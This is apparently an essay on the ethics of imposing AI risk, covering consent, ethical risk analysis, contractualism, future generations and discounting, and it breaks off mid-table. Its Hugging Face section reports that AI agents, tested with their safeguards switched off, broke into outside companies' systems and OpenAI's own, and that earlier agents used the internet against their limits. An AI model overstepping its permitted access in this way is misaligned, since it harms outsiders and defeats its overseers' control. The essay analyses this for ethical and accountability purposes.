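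Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5 when Häggström wrote in August 2025. He concludes that Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver for three reasons: nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asked.

The second difference is less clear-cut than the other two. As Häggström says, GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, so the intended benefit is larger as well as the possible harm. His conclusion depends on the harm still being many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit, and on its probability not being minute. A reader who put that probability at one in a trillion could accept the refusal in the taxi and still approve the release. GPT-5 went on to cause no such catastrophe, but this doesn't establish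 that releasing it was justified, just as the bridge holding didn't show that the engineer was right to leave it unreinforced.

The third difference is consent. In medicine, *informed consent* means that a patient hears about the risks of a treatment and may refuse it. Häggström asks whether AI companies need such consent from everyone they endanger, and finds that the idea transfers badly. If everyone may refuse, everyone has a veto, which leads to the same stalemate as a contract theory based on actual agreement. Such vetoes would have stopped most of the technology people now rely on.

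Hansson refuses to call it informed consent when companies ask everyone and go ahead because most people agreed. In words that Häggström quotes, this "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A patient can avoid an operation by refusing it, but someone who votes against an AI system and loses is still exposed to it. Declining to use the product protects her only from the risks of using it.

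Hansson has other reasons for keeping informed consent out of collective decisions. Nobody can identify the affected people precisely enough to ask them all. He also thinks the request for consent comes too late. A patient typically accepts or refuses a treatment that somebody else has already worked out. If the public can only accept or reject a finished proposal, it has no part in developing the alternatives. People might want a slower schedule or a narrower product, and a yes-or-no question wouldn't let them say so.

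He leaves room for informed consent in a company's dealings with individuals, such as customers and employees. An AI company can tell a customer about a product's known faults and let her decide whether to buy it. Patients consent to new drugs although some side effects appear only after years of use. They need an honest account of what the doctors don't know, and an AI company can give its customers the same kind of account. This is a reply to people who would object that consent to a new technology can't be informed while its risks are unknown.

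Häggström finds one earlier case in which a few people risked everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Three of them looked into it, judged it very unlikely, and recommended more research because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The test went ahead, and people outside the project couldn't object because it was secret.

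Where individual consent fails, Häggström wants companies to get democratic consent from the population as a whole before going ahead. Hansson's rule instead requires that each person gain from the arrangement, even if nobody asked her. Both protections are weaker than a patient's right to refuse, but they require more of a developer than showing that total benefits outweigh total risks.

### Ethical risk analysis

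To apply any of this to a particular decision, an analyst first has to know who is in what position. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes a method with three steps:

1. Identify the people concerned and sort them into risk-exposed, beneficiaries and decision-makers.
2. Classify the roles in more detail and look for combinations that are ethically problematic.
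3. Deliberate further on each individual's risks and benefits, on how these are distributed, on rights, and on power.

Hansson and a colleague had earlier built a model consisting of seven questions about the relationships between the same three roles. They tried it on railway examples.

The same person can be exposed to a risk, benefit from it and decide to take it, like a motorist on a trip of her own. A villager who lives beside a motorway with no exit nearby may only be exposed. The manager of a haulage firm who sets tight delivery times benefits and decides, but is not exposed to the danger on the road. The villager's and the manager's positions are the obvious ones to worry about, especially when they occur together, because then one party benefits from a risk that falls on another who has no say.

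The third step also covers subsidiary roles, such as those of experts and journalists, who influence what everyone else knows about the risk. Hansson intends the method to supplement an ordinary risk analysis, which is still needed to estimate how probable and severe the harms are.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.) OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. To find the upper limit of their abilities, it had switched off safeguards that normally prevent such attacks.

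Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Five of the datasets belonged to customers, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that those exposed also included a customer of Modal Labs and a user of a service that OpenAI didn't name. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

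These are the parties the agents reached, but more were exposed to the risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, mentions a bank or a hospital as a possible target of a similar breach. Nobody could have named Hugging Face before the test, but an analyst could have listed "organisations whose systems the agents might reach if they got out", which would have been enough for the first step.

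**Who benefited?** OpenAI learned what its models could do, which a developer needs to know to choose safeguards. Other people can benefit from this knowledge too, and OpenAI published its findings partly to help people who defend computer systems. It also gave Hugging Face access to a programme for using its models in defence. Hugging Face therefore had some interest in tests of this kind, like anyone else with a computer system to protect.

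**Who decided?** OpenAI's staff chose the test and the level of safeguards. According to Axios's account of OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call judged that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, another team at the company had seen agents use the internet when they weren't allowed to. Hugging Face had no part in any of these decisions.

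OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until about a week after the main attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement on 20 July.

| Party | Exposed | Benefited from the test | Decided |
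|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, directly | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Hugging Face's customers | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Users of other services that the agents entered | Yes | Indirectly | No |

OpenAI's staff set the conditions of the test in which the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they could have stopped the test. OpenAI says that it did not intend the agents' behaviour, and one could object that the agents made the decision to attack. But if the agents counted as the decision-makers, the people they harmed would have nobody to hold responsible.

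Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, takes the same position in a suit against OpenAI. LASST claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Lotz notes that a recent California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

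As for the second step, OpenAI made the decisions and got the main benefit, while the outsiders were exposed and had no say. The case is somewhat less one-sided because OpenAI was also exposed, which gave it a reason of its own to keep the agents contained, though evidently not a strong enough one.

The third step requires weighing risks and benefits for each party separately. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, he argues that the potential public harm from such tests may exceed the benefit of developing the technology. This argument compares total harm with total benefit, so even if the benefit were greater, Hugging Face could still have a complaint.

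The strength of the complaint depends on what OpenAI had reason to believe. If a breakout had seemed almost impossible, Hugging Face's expected loss would have been tiny, and its own share of the general benefit of safety testing might have outweighed that loss. But it is hard to maintain that a breakout still seemed almost impossible after the June alert. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI concedes less, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

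LASST accuses OpenAI of making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). This may be a fair point about blame, but a shared problem is worse for the people exposed, because the same thing could happen to them through any of several companies.

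If Hugging Face had a right not to be exposed to this risk by OpenAI, OpenAI owes it something now. Its CEO, Clément Delangue, asked for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million in computing power to develop better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when Jacobs described the demands in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Jacobs also mentions security researchers who blame human error, particularly a badly configured test environment, and infers that if they are right, the case for an industry-wide response is weaker. Even then, OpenAI's mistake would have harmed others.

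People can claim compensation only for harms they know about. According to SGGP, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. If the allegation is true, other outsiders may have been exposed without ever learning of it.

Delangue said he didn't want to sue, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of his CNN interview. He gave cooperation as one reason, but added that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. Given this imbalance of power, we can't infer that a small company considers the outcome fair when it accepts friendly talks instead of suing. A state government is in a better position to press the claim, though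 it may have aims of its own.

OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June, for which an outside examination would be most useful to an ethical analysis. The public knows about that decision only from OpenAI's own report.

An ethical risk analysis in June would have required OpenAI to write down that outsiders were carrying part of the risk and to ask what they were getting in return, though it would not have shown how likely a breakout was. Some possible measures to benefit outsiders cost little compared with the damage, such as an outside observer with the authority to stop a test, or a fund for anyone the agents harm. With these measures, capability testing could come close to a system that works to everyone's advantage. A ban on testing would not obviously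 protect Hugging Face better, since developers would then release models without knowing what they could do.

### Prospects beforehand, or harm afterwards?

OpenAI could tell Hugging Face that the risk was small when the test began, and Hugging Face could reply that the break-in happened. Contract theorists disagree about whether the earlier risk or the actual outcome matters. In T. M. Scanlon's version of the theory, *contractualism*, an action is right if it is permitted by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and objections from different people don't add up. The person with the strongest complaint prevails, however many people have weaker complaints on the other side.

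Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, works out how this applies to risk. In his main example, retold by Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill one million children unless we produce a vaccine. We can produce only one:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
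- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed, but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom we can already name.

Put a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. For each child, Vaccine 1 is worth 8, and Vaccine 2 is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

*Ex ante* contractualists judge people's complaints by their prospects beforehand. A child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is therefore a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and so much weaker than the complaint against a paralysed leg. Frick chooses Vaccine 2 for this reason. He rejects Vaccine 3 because the children we can name would have a complaint against certain death.

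*Ex post* contractualists look at the harms people end up suffering. With Vaccine 2 we should expect about 1,000 deaths, and the chance that no child dies is practically zero. So at least one child will have a complaint about losing her life, which is stronger than any complaint about a leg, and they therefore choose Vaccine 1. Scanlon originally took this view but later changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

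Frick argues that we can justify Vaccine 2 to every child separately. If we cared only about one girl, Ann, we would choose it for her. The same holds for every other child, so whatever happens we can say that we did what was best for each of them. Rüger finds this argument very seductive, but he rejects it because of cases like the following.

A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of ordinary glass. You must choose between letting him shoot at that box, which will kill the hostage inside, and letting him shoot at the other 25. Their glass is strong enough to stop the bullets, but the splinters will disfigure the hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds tell you to save her, because a death outweighs any number of minor injuries. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows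 who is in the weak one. The prospects for each hostage are:

- one death: (25 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 26 ≈ 9.62
- 25 injuries: (25 × 9.5 + 1 × 10) / 26 ≈ 9.52

Letting the villain kill somebody is now in each hostage's interest beforehand, so Frick has to allow it. Rüger cannot see why covering the glass should make this difference. The comparison also lets 25 small injuries outweigh a death, which is the kind of adding up across people that contractualists wanted to avoid. He concludes that contractualists should keep the ex post approach and amend it.

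*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes solving this problem by discounting complaints only for *objective* risk, meaning real chance in the world, and not for our ignorance. The person in the weak box is already there, so her complaint keeps its full strength even though we don't know who she is. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist, and thinks it a weakness for a moral theory to depend on them. The proposal would also be hard to apply to AI. The inner workings of a finished model may already determine whether it will turn against people, in which case this looks like a matter of chance only because of our ignorance. We would then have to know whether the model will turn against people before we could tell how strong the complaints are.

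Compensation is another difficulty for the ex ante view. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* concludes that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If only prospects matter, Hugging Face's complaint might have been slight when the test began, and the break-in would add nothing to it. Yet most people would think the break-in gives Hugging Face a claim to compensation. Hansson can explain this more easily, because on his view the overridden right still has some moral weight.

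### When everyone would die together

In the vaccine example, the children live or die independently, but a catastrophe caused by AI could kill everyone at once. We can see what difference this makes by adding a fourth vaccine, which has a 99.9% chance of saving all the children unharmed and a 0.1% chance of failing for all of them.

| | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value for each child beforehand | 9.99 | 9.99 |
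| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that at least one child dies | Practically 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance that every child dies | Practically 0% | 0.1% |

Ex ante contractualists must treat the two vaccines alike, because each child's prospects are the same with either vaccine. In their view, a person's complaint about a 0.1% risk of death is equally strong whether or not everybody else would die too.

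Ex post contractualists must decide whether to discount the complaints in an outcome by the probability of that outcome. Vaccine 4 will probably give nobody a complaint, but it might give everyone one. If they discount, the complaint about death becomes very weak, and they should prefer Vaccine 4 to Vaccine 1. They would then forbid Vaccine 2, which is sure to kill a few people, and permit Vaccine 4, which might kill everyone. With AI, they would be stricter about a product that is certain to kill one of its many users than about one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity. If they don't discount at all, they must forbid Vaccine 4, but for the same reason they must forbid driving, since every trip could kill someone.

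Refusing to add up different people's complaints can even favour taking the risk. Suppose again that an AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that healthy people get nothing from it. On the scale from 0 to 10, each of them loses 0.1 in expectation. A patient who will otherwise die soon has a 5% chance that the project will cure her and give her a life worth 8, so her complaint is 0.4 if the company stops. If it continues, the strongest complaint is only about 0.1. An ex ante contractualist who minimises the strongest complaint should therefore let the company continue, although almost eight billion people would be worse off in expectation. Hansson's rule would require the company to stop, because the exposure doesn't work to the healthy people's advantage.

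A contractualist could reply that a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to be saved. In this example it would have to count for more than four times as much, and for even more if the patient had a better chance of a cure. It seems more promising to admit that contractualists describe only what we owe to each individual and deliberately leave out the overall value of an outcome. That value accounts for most of what makes extinction worse than a single death, including the number of people who die and the loss of everyone who might have come after them.

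## What changes when the people at risk are not yet born?

Hansson's rule requires an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. People alive at the same time can keep such a system fair by refusing risks, suing, or imposing similar risks themselves, but future people can't do any of this to those who died before they were born.

The most obvious change is that the people at risk cannot consent to the risk. A government could appoint a guardian to speak for later generations, much as a court appoints one for an infant. But a guardian can only judge what those people would have reason to accept, and that judgement isn't their consent.

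The prospects for compensation are slightly better. A company could put $1 million in a trust for later victims, and at 2% a year above inflation it would grow to about $52 million in 200 years. Trustees would have to keep the money safe throughout, and then recognise that a harm in 2226 came from a decision in 2026. The people who made the decision would be dead by then, so they couldn't explain it or add more money.

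The risk is no longer reciprocal. Drivers have a selfish reason to keep speed limits sensible, because other drivers can hurt them. People alive today have no such reason to be careful with the distant future, since nothing that happens in 2200 can hurt them.

The remaining condition is that the exposed person should gain. Later generations inherit medicines, dams and scientific knowledge along with the dangers, and they will pass both on. If every generation inherits more good than harm, they all benefit, even though none of them returns anything to the generations before it. A dam that supplies a valley for 150 years may meet this condition despite a small chance of failure, but a toxic waste dump that gives later people nothing does not.

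### Can people who do not exist have rights?

Some philosophers argue that people who do not exist have no rights, so nobody can wrong them now. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, answers with a case about climate policy. People today could spend their resources on limiting climate change, but they choose trivial benefits for themselves, although they know that people two thousand years from now will suffer dramatically. A century later another generation solves the problem, and the distant people escape the worst of it. Floris thinks the present generation still wronged them when it made that choice, by not taking their claims into account.

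If he is right, it isn't enough to say that future people will have rights once they exist, because by then nothing bad happens to them. Floris proposes that they already have moral status as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can respect for their own sake. He ranks expected persons below actual ones, so he thinks their rights are real but weaker. He thinks respecting those rights should be a key priority, but that strong longtermism goes too far.

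The case resembles that of the reckless driver who hits nobody, and most people will probably agree that the present generation did something wrong. It is harder to say whether that generation wronged anyone in particular, because an expected person could turn out to be any of countless possible people, whereas a dead woman's wishes belong to a specific person.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a country must choose between conserving its natural resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for people now. People in 2300 will have lives rated 8 if the country conserves and 5 if it depletes, on a scale where 0 is a life no better than never existing and 10 is an excellent life.

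The policy also affects who those people are, because it changes where their ancestors work, whom they meet and when they have children. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, point out that a difference of a few milliseconds in timing is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*). After nearly three centuries, probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

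Suppose Maria is born in 2290 in the depleted country and has a life worth 5. She complains that her ancestors took 3 points of well-being from her. But if they had conserved, somebody else would have been born with a life worth 8, and Maria would never have existed.

On a widely used account of harm, an act harms you only if you would have been better off without it. Depletion therefore did not harm Maria or her contemporaries. Many people also believe that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody. In Parfit's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "bad" act must be "bad for" someone. Anyone who accepts both ideas must conclude that depletion was not wrong, which is very hard to believe.

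The same reasoning applies to deaths. Suppose a company releases an AI model in 2026 that changes how nearly everyone works and lives, and in 2150 a flaw in it kills a woman of twenty. She would not have existed without the release. If her twenty years were worth living, the release did not harm her on this account, although the flaw killed her. But an engineer who learns of the flaw in 2149 and leaves it alone does harm her on this account, because she is already alive and would be better off if he fixed it.

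One response is to drop the requirement that a bad choice must have a victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many moral philosophers had come to regard this as the obvious solution by the 1980s. On this view, depletion is worse because lives worth 5 are worse than lives worth 8, whoever lives them. This gives the right verdict on depletion, but Maria still has no complaint of her own, so it doesn't help extend Hansson's right against risk exposure to her.

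Another response is to change the account of harm. Philosophers such as Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin reject the requirement that a harmful act leave someone worse off than she would otherwise have been. On their view, an act can harm someone by causing her pain or early death, even if she owes her existence to it. This seems right for the woman killed at twenty, but it is less convincing for Maria, who has a decent life and can only say that other people might have had better ones.

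Contractualists can ask whether whoever lives in 2300 would have a reasonable objection to a principle that permits depletion, instead of asking about Maria in particular. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in her thesis, *What we owe to future people*, that contractualism avoids the non-identity problem and can include future people despite their differences from people alive now. This approach suits the ethics of risk well, since companies also endanger living people without knowing who they are. But it works only if somebody is alive in 2300, so it would not work if humanity had gone extinct by then.

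### Worse lives and missing lives

In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, tlevin (2022) recalls a student who said he cared about children going hungry today and not about hypothetical future people. The remark conflates whether hunger in 2100 matters as much as hunger now with whether it would be bad if nobody were born to live in 2100. Someone can care a great deal about hunger in 2100 without caring at all whether anyone is born to live then.

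To illustrate the difference with small numbers, suppose 10 people are alive, each with 40 units of well-being still to come, and 100 people could live after them. For simplicity, suppose also that the 10 would not mind being the last generation.

| Outcome | Present people | Later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 10 × 40 = 400 | 100 × 80 = 8,000 | 8,400 |
| Poor future, with different people | 400 | 100 × 30 = 3,000 | 3,400 |
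| No more births | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Sudden extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, regardless of who has it. Sudden extinction results in 8,400 fewer units of well-being than the good future, and about 95% of that loss comes from the absence of people who would have lived later. On this view, a peaceful end through childlessness is nearly as bad as sudden extinction and much worse than the poor future.

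Defenders of *person-affecting views* count only what is better or worse for particular people. On the narrowest version, only people alive now matter, so sudden extinction counts as a loss of 400 units and the other two outcomes count as no loss. A broader version includes everybody who will ever live. But the people in the poor future would not have existed in the good one, so even on this version their future is not worse for anyone.

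Many person-affecting theorists therefore add that it is bad to create a miserable life, although it isn't good to create a happy one. This lets them object to futures full of suffering, but it can also make extinction better than a mostly happy future. Suppose that 5 of the 100 people in the good future had lives worth −20 each. Those lives would count for −100 and the 95 happy ones for nothing, so it would be better to have no more births. If the future were five times as long with the same share of miserable lives, those lives would count for −500. That would outweigh the 400 units that present people stand to lose, so even sudden extinction would be better.

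The total view also has an unwelcome result. It ranks 10,000 people with lives worth 1 each above 100 people with lives worth 80 each, because the first group has the larger sum. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. Someone who rejects both extremes can still think that extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it involves, but will find it hard to say how large that loss would be.

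### The complaints of future people

Contractualists have difficulty justifying work on the far future even when everyone's existence is settled. Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as living ones, but she argues that these claims are usually too weak to justify such work.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can fund either treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or research on AI security for a country of 100 million people. Each person in the country faces a one in a million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation. Arthur's choice represents the choice between helping people now and trying to improve the far future, where we can rarely change anyone's prospects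 by much.

Ex ante, each patient has a complaint about nearly certain death. Each citizen's complaint is about a 1 in 2 million chance of death, so it is about two million times weaker. A contractualist who compares complaints one by one must choose the patients.

Some philosophers allow people to add up complaints that are not too much weaker than those on the other side. To test whether the citizens' complaints qualify, Curran gives the case of Harry, who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. Harry has to help, although crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Curran argues that if Harry may not put that risk ahead of the child's life, then complaints based on such risks are too weak to be added up against the patients' deaths.

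The ex post view also favors the patients, though it looks more promising for the research because fifty deaths are worse than ten. Arthur doesn't expect fifty deaths, because an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or none. He is almost certain that the research will save nobody. Curran counts 100 million complaints of death but discounts each to 1 in 2 million, so the patients' complaints still take priority.

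Curran credits Kacper Kowalczyk with an objection to the order of these steps. If Arthur first decided which complaints were strong enough to count and only then discounted them for being improbable, the 100 million possible deaths would count and would outweigh the ten. Curran replies that the same procedure would forbid airlines from opening a much faster route over an island with one inhabitant, because a plane might crash on him. Her reply is good, since few people would accept so strict a rule.

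Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, also disputes that strong longtermism fits plausible moral theories other than consequentialism. But one could equally conclude that those theories are flawed. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million. A government can protect the city or save one sick man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but contractualism seems to require saving Donald. Curran admits that this would be very hard to accept.

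She suggests judging whole programmes of protection instead of single projects. A government that protected 2,000 such cities, each facing an independent risk, would have a 63% chance of protecting at least one that needed it. But a complaint discounted to 63% is still weaker than Donald's. The government would have to protect about 9,200 cities to raise the chance to 99%. Officials could also attach a useless project to a successful programme and claim the same justification for it.

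Curran's other suggestion seems better. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives in an earthquake, so over a long enough period they can expect the buildings to save somebody. A longer period doesn't make a doubtful attempt to steer the far future any more reliable. In AI, a tested method for keeping agents out of other people's computers resembles such a building, but a plan to improve the values of civilisation in 2500 doesn't. Curran groups rogue AI with the catastrophes that contractualists would usually have to neglect, but her distinction could support some of the work against it.

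Her cases also concern whom to help, and a developer who creates a risk is in a different position from Arthur, who only finds one. The people who would benefit from a model's release are normally customers who want a better product, and perhaps some patients whom it would help later, rather than ten dying patients. The complaints of people in 2300 may be weak enough to be outweighed even by these benefits, as the islander's complaint is, but Arthur's case doesn't show that they must be.

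Curran doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. She still thinks a plausible theory should let us guard against catastrophes and forbid us to let a train kill a man just to spare its passengers a delay, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

### Discounting

So far a death in 2500 has counted as much as a death today, except on Floris's view. Economists who compare costs and benefits over time usually apply a *discount rate*, which reduces the weight of later effects by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a yearly rate *r*, something that happens *t* years from now has the weight 1/(1 + r)ᵗ. One million deaths would then count as the following number of present deaths:

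| Yearly rate | 200 years away | 500 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 137,000 | 6,900 |
| 3% | 2,700 | 0.4 |

If we discount future deaths at 3% a year, one death today outweighs 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. By the same calculation, someone in 1526 should have saved one neighbour rather than two million people in 2026.

Whether that is absurd depends on the reason for discounting. *Pure time preference* means giving later well-being less weight only because it is later. Frank Ramsey thought this indefensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists his 1928 work on saving among the important utilitarian contributions. Defenders of pure time preference point out that people may care more about those close to them, and that without it the present generation might have to sacrifice nearly everything for its many successors.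 These are serious reasons, but they don't support a constant yearly rate. I am no closer to people in 2500 than to people in 2600, yet at a yearly rate of 3%, a death in 2500 counts 19 times as much as one in 2600.

Economic growth gives a better reason to discount, but only for money. An extra $100 helps a rich person less than a poor one. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, it makes sense to discount later dollars by about 2% a year. This is no reason to treat later deaths as less bad. The argument also reverses if a catastrophe leaves later people poorer than we are.

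Uncertainty is a good reason to discount deaths as well, because the people at risk may never exist. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out from some other cause. The chance that anybody is left in 500 years is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so a harm at that date should keep about 61% of its weight. Uncertainty alone would justify the weight in the last row of the table only if humanity's chance of surviving 500 years were 1 in 2.6 million. Anyone who has already multiplied a harm by its probability should not discount it again for the same uncertainty.

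### The paralysis argument

If far-future deaths carry most of the moral weight of present ones, they also create a problem for ordinary morality. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who accept a strong constraint against doing harm should do almost nothing, which is absurd.

If you drive to the supermarket for milk, you slightly delay other drivers, which may change when somebody conceives a child and therefore which child is born. That child will affect other people's lives, including when they have children, so the effects spread. Some of the people born as a result will cause fatal car accidents, and others will prevent accidents that would otherwise have happened. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that you have probably changed a conception once you have affected 700,000 days of people's lives in any way. A single trip may not do that, but the risk is considerable. Over the centuries,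 the deaths you cause and prevent could run into the thousands or more.

A utilitarian can let the deaths we cause and the deaths we prevent cancel out, as long as there is no reason to expect more of one than of the other. Most deontologists cannot do this, because they think the reason against killing is stronger than the reason to save. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar and either saves a life or kills someone, with about equal chances as far as you know, so deontologists should refuse to roll.

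Suppose, for illustration, that a trip will cause 100 deaths and prevent 100, and that killing counts twice as much as saving:

- driving: −200 + 100 = −100
- staying at home: −100 + 100 = 0

If you stay at home, you can expect about as many deaths and rescues as if you went out, but you only allow them to happen. Deaths you merely allow don't get double weight, while rescues keep their full weight because benefits seem to matter equally whether we produce or allow them. For example, if you had a vial of medicine that could save one person, you should leave it to somebody who could use it to save five. The milk is worth far less than the difference of 100, so you should stay at home, and the same holds for almost everything else you might do.

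The calculation weights moral reasons by their probability, as Lazar recommends, so it is a problem for the version of deontology that works best for ordinary risks.

MacAskill and Mogensen discuss James Lenman's view that people should ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. They answer that no fixed probability can mark off such effects. If a button's chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore, you should still think again on learning that it could kill a million. This argument works against a probability threshold, but Lenman's defenders could instead draw the line by what evidence the person has. The driver has some reason to think that her trip will lead to deaths, but no idea how it will or who will die. Lenman's defenders would then have to explain why that kind of ignorance excuses her.

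Most of the deaths also depend on what other people freely do, so one could say that those people did the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen object that an arms trader may not sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if a competitor would make the sale anyway. But the trader knows what his customer intends, and his case shows only that other people's choices don't always excuse us. This defense therefore seems stronger than MacAskill and Mogensen allow.

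Ex ante contractualists can say that the trip makes nobody's prospects worse. It is as likely to prevent any particular person's death as to cause it, and the driver gets her milk. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an ambulance whose on-board AI makes it run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients inside. The ambulance might improve everyone's prospects, but they think it would be wrong for a community to use it. Many people will agree, but committed ex ante contractualists already have to let the villain kill a hostage behind opaque glass, so accepting the ambulance would be only a small further concession.

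The non-identity problem may also limit the harm the driver can do. If an act can harm only people who would have existed without it, the driver will eventually run out of possible victims. But MacAskill and Mogensen expect this to take hundreds or thousands of years, and the deaths before then would be more than enough to outweigh the benefit of the milk.

Finally, someone might deny that you avoid doing harm by sitting still. If an earthquake throws you on top of a person who cannot breathe under your weight, you kill her by not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen think this case is unusual, though they aren't fully confident that their argument requires people to sit still. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something almost as bad, such as a life without plans or intentions.

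MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to escape this problem by aiming at the far future directly, for example by working to prevent an engineered pandemic. The expected benefits of such work may be as large as the unforeseeable harms, so a deontologist is permitted to do it. She may do little else, because "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Those who find this too demanding can weaken the constraint against harm, perhaps by limiting it to harms that the agent has a specific reason to expect. That would excuse someone making a trip to the shop, but not a company that has watched its AI agents break into other people's systems. MacAskill and Mogensen's solution also requires a great deal of foresight, because someone who cannot tell whether a trip to the shop will kill more people than it saves would have to know that her project will make the coming centuries better.

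## What can be known about the far-future effects of a decision on AI?

Nobody has scored a large set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Tarsney writes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that he knows of no such data. Even forecasts over shorter periods are often hard to score. For example, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?* lists a prediction from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion. The prediction included no margin of error or probability, so it is unclear whether it counts as a success.

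### Forecasts over 25 years

One of the longest proper tests of forecasting uses questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to political experts in 1988 and 1997. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes, such as a province breaking away from Canada.

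The main measure was the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
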